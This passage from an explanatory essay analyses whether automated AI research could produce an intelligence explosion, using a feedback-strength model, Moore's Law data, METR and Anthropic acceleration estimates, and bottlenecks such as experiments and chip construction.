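Economists ask the same question without trying to measure intelligence. They compare how much an improvement speeds up research with how much harder the next improvement is to make.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies research output by s, because better AI systems do more of the research. Suppose also that each doubling takes d times as much work as the one before. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of d/s. We can define the strength of the loop as

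r = ln(s)/ln(d).

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, even if nobody adds chips or people. If r is less than 1, each takes longer. In both examples below, research output doubles each time (s = 2), and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | Work for the next doubling | r | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1.5 times as much | 1.7 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 months |
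| Below the threshold | 3 times as much | 0.6 | 12, 18, 27, 41 months |

In the first case, the doubling times never add up to more than 48 months, however many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite within four years. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes an analysis that calls the first case a "software singularity" and the second a "software fizzle". In practice, improvements would become harder to find long before efficiency was infinite, and r would fall below 1.

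Naam's square law fits the same definition. Each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last, while the designer does only twice as much, so r is ½. If the work grows exponentially with intelligence, d keeps rising and r falls towards zero. Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, used a comparison with chess to describe an intermediate case. If the rate of improvement grows with the logarithm of intelligence, he wrote, then over a time T intelligence grows roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line.

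Good's prediction therefore requires more than a machine that can do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even complete automation would not cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding ideas rose fast enough.

### What happened with Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the best-measured example of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

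This looks like strong support for Naam, but the arithmetic is less discouraging. Over the roughly 40 years they studied, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times. Spread evenly, an 18-fold increase in researchers is an increase of

18^(1/20) ≈ 1.16,

or about 16% per doubling. So d was only about 1.16. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the output of chip research, r would have been nearly 5, and progress would have accelerated sharply.

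Faster chips did not offset the growing difficulty of chip research, because they could not do most of the research. The calculation counts only human researchers, and their numbers rose despite any help they got from better computers. The history of Moore's Law shows that chip research became harder, and that fully automating it might have made up for this. It provides little evidence about AI research, where d may be very different.

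*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if more people work in parallel and share their results. Economists disagree about AI itself mainly because they have few measurements of either d or s.

### Estimates for AI

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the loop's strength from public data. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and the resources used to improve it have both tripled every year. Under that assumption, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, compared with 1.16 times in the history of Moore's Law. AI therefore has to double research output with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace constant.

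One estimate of how much AI helps research uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It puts the effect of doubling efficiency at about 4.5 points on a model's score, and each point has to raise research output by about 15% to reach the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which puts r at 0.56.

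Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold estimate is probably too high and that the gain from each point is rising. Their result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table recalculates r with the other estimates they cite, leaving everything else the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | training small models on text | 0.21 |
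| 2.5 times | training the largest models on text | 0.47 |
| 3 times | training on text, the estimate they use | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 0.64 |
| 10 times | all stages of development | 1.18 |

The highest estimate in the table puts the loop above the threshold, so nobody can yet rule out an explosion. But this doesn't show that one has begun, because the calculation also uses a self-reported gain that is probably inflated.

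A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If r is 0.56, one unit of improvement leads to a further 0.56, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. In this model, AI can more than double the growth that people and hardware would produce alone, without making growth self-sustaining.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam now estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures its strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, r is 0.1 to 0.2, well below their main estimate. He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies and says he could be wrong about an explosion, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

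One of his reasons is that OpenAI's agents still need help with research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. Fully automated research would require them to complete long chains of much larger tasks. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. In their analysis, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last.

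### AI's share of the work

AI companies' own figures can overstate how much AI improves AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. According to Naam, the company's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

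Lines of code are also a misleading measure of productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A post quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

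The pace of progress is a better measure, since it is what an explosion would change. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its estimate as at least 1.5 times. The system card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7 times, less than METR's 1.9 because the card left out newer, unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

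METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI raised the pace of progress by about 70%. Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Finishing one task 12 times faster may not speed up overall progress by as much, because the person may then wait longer for something else.

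METR's report is the strongest evidence so far against Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what caused the speedup could help other developers go faster too. Anthropic's index may also exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

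A loop with an r of 0.56 could produce a doubling of speed, so a doubling does not mean that Anthropic has passed the threshold. To show that r exceeds 1, METR would have to find that progress kept accelerating while people, chips and data stayed constant, but all three are still growing.

### Experiments and chip factories

An AI that wrote perfect code instantly would still have to find out whether its ideas worked. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which takes chips and time. Such experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

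*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a rough rule for partial automation. If AI does half of the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half, which is like doubling the number of researchers. If AI does 90% of the tasks, it is like having ten times as many researchers. Once AI does all of them, progress is limited by the number of chips available to run it.

Experiments can become the limit sooner. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and programming and 40% waiting for results. Making the thinking and programming 50 times faster shortens the project to

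0.6/50 + 0.4 ≈ 0.41

of its original length, so the whole project is only 2.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it 2.5 times as fast. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments unless the company gets more. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

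Better algorithms may not be enough even if experiments are plentiful. Some of the largest past gains appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is the model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms help until A equals T, after which capability stays at T² however good they become. Raising it further takes more training compute, and therefore more chips or longer runs.

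An AI that designs better software can use it immediately, but a better chip has to be manufactured first, which takes months in an existing factory and years if the company has to build a new one. The company also has to secure machines, memory and electricity. Algorithms could therefore improve rapidly until they reach the limits of existing chips, after which progress would slow to the pace of construction. AI can speed up construction too, by earning money to pay for it and by designing better factories, but Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic feedback loops to be slower. Local opposition can also block construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

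It isn't clear how soon any of this will matter. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would present major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during its investigation. Patel expects automated researchers to succeed because AI research resembles mathematics, where computers can check many answers and models have improved very quickly.

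The loop could also speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become much better at problems with checkable answers, including parts of its own design, while improving more slowly at work that needs judgement or experience of the world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise questions the common inference that AI would surpass people in every field soon after AI research is automated. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits eventually to turn any runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows how capable AI would be when growth levels off.
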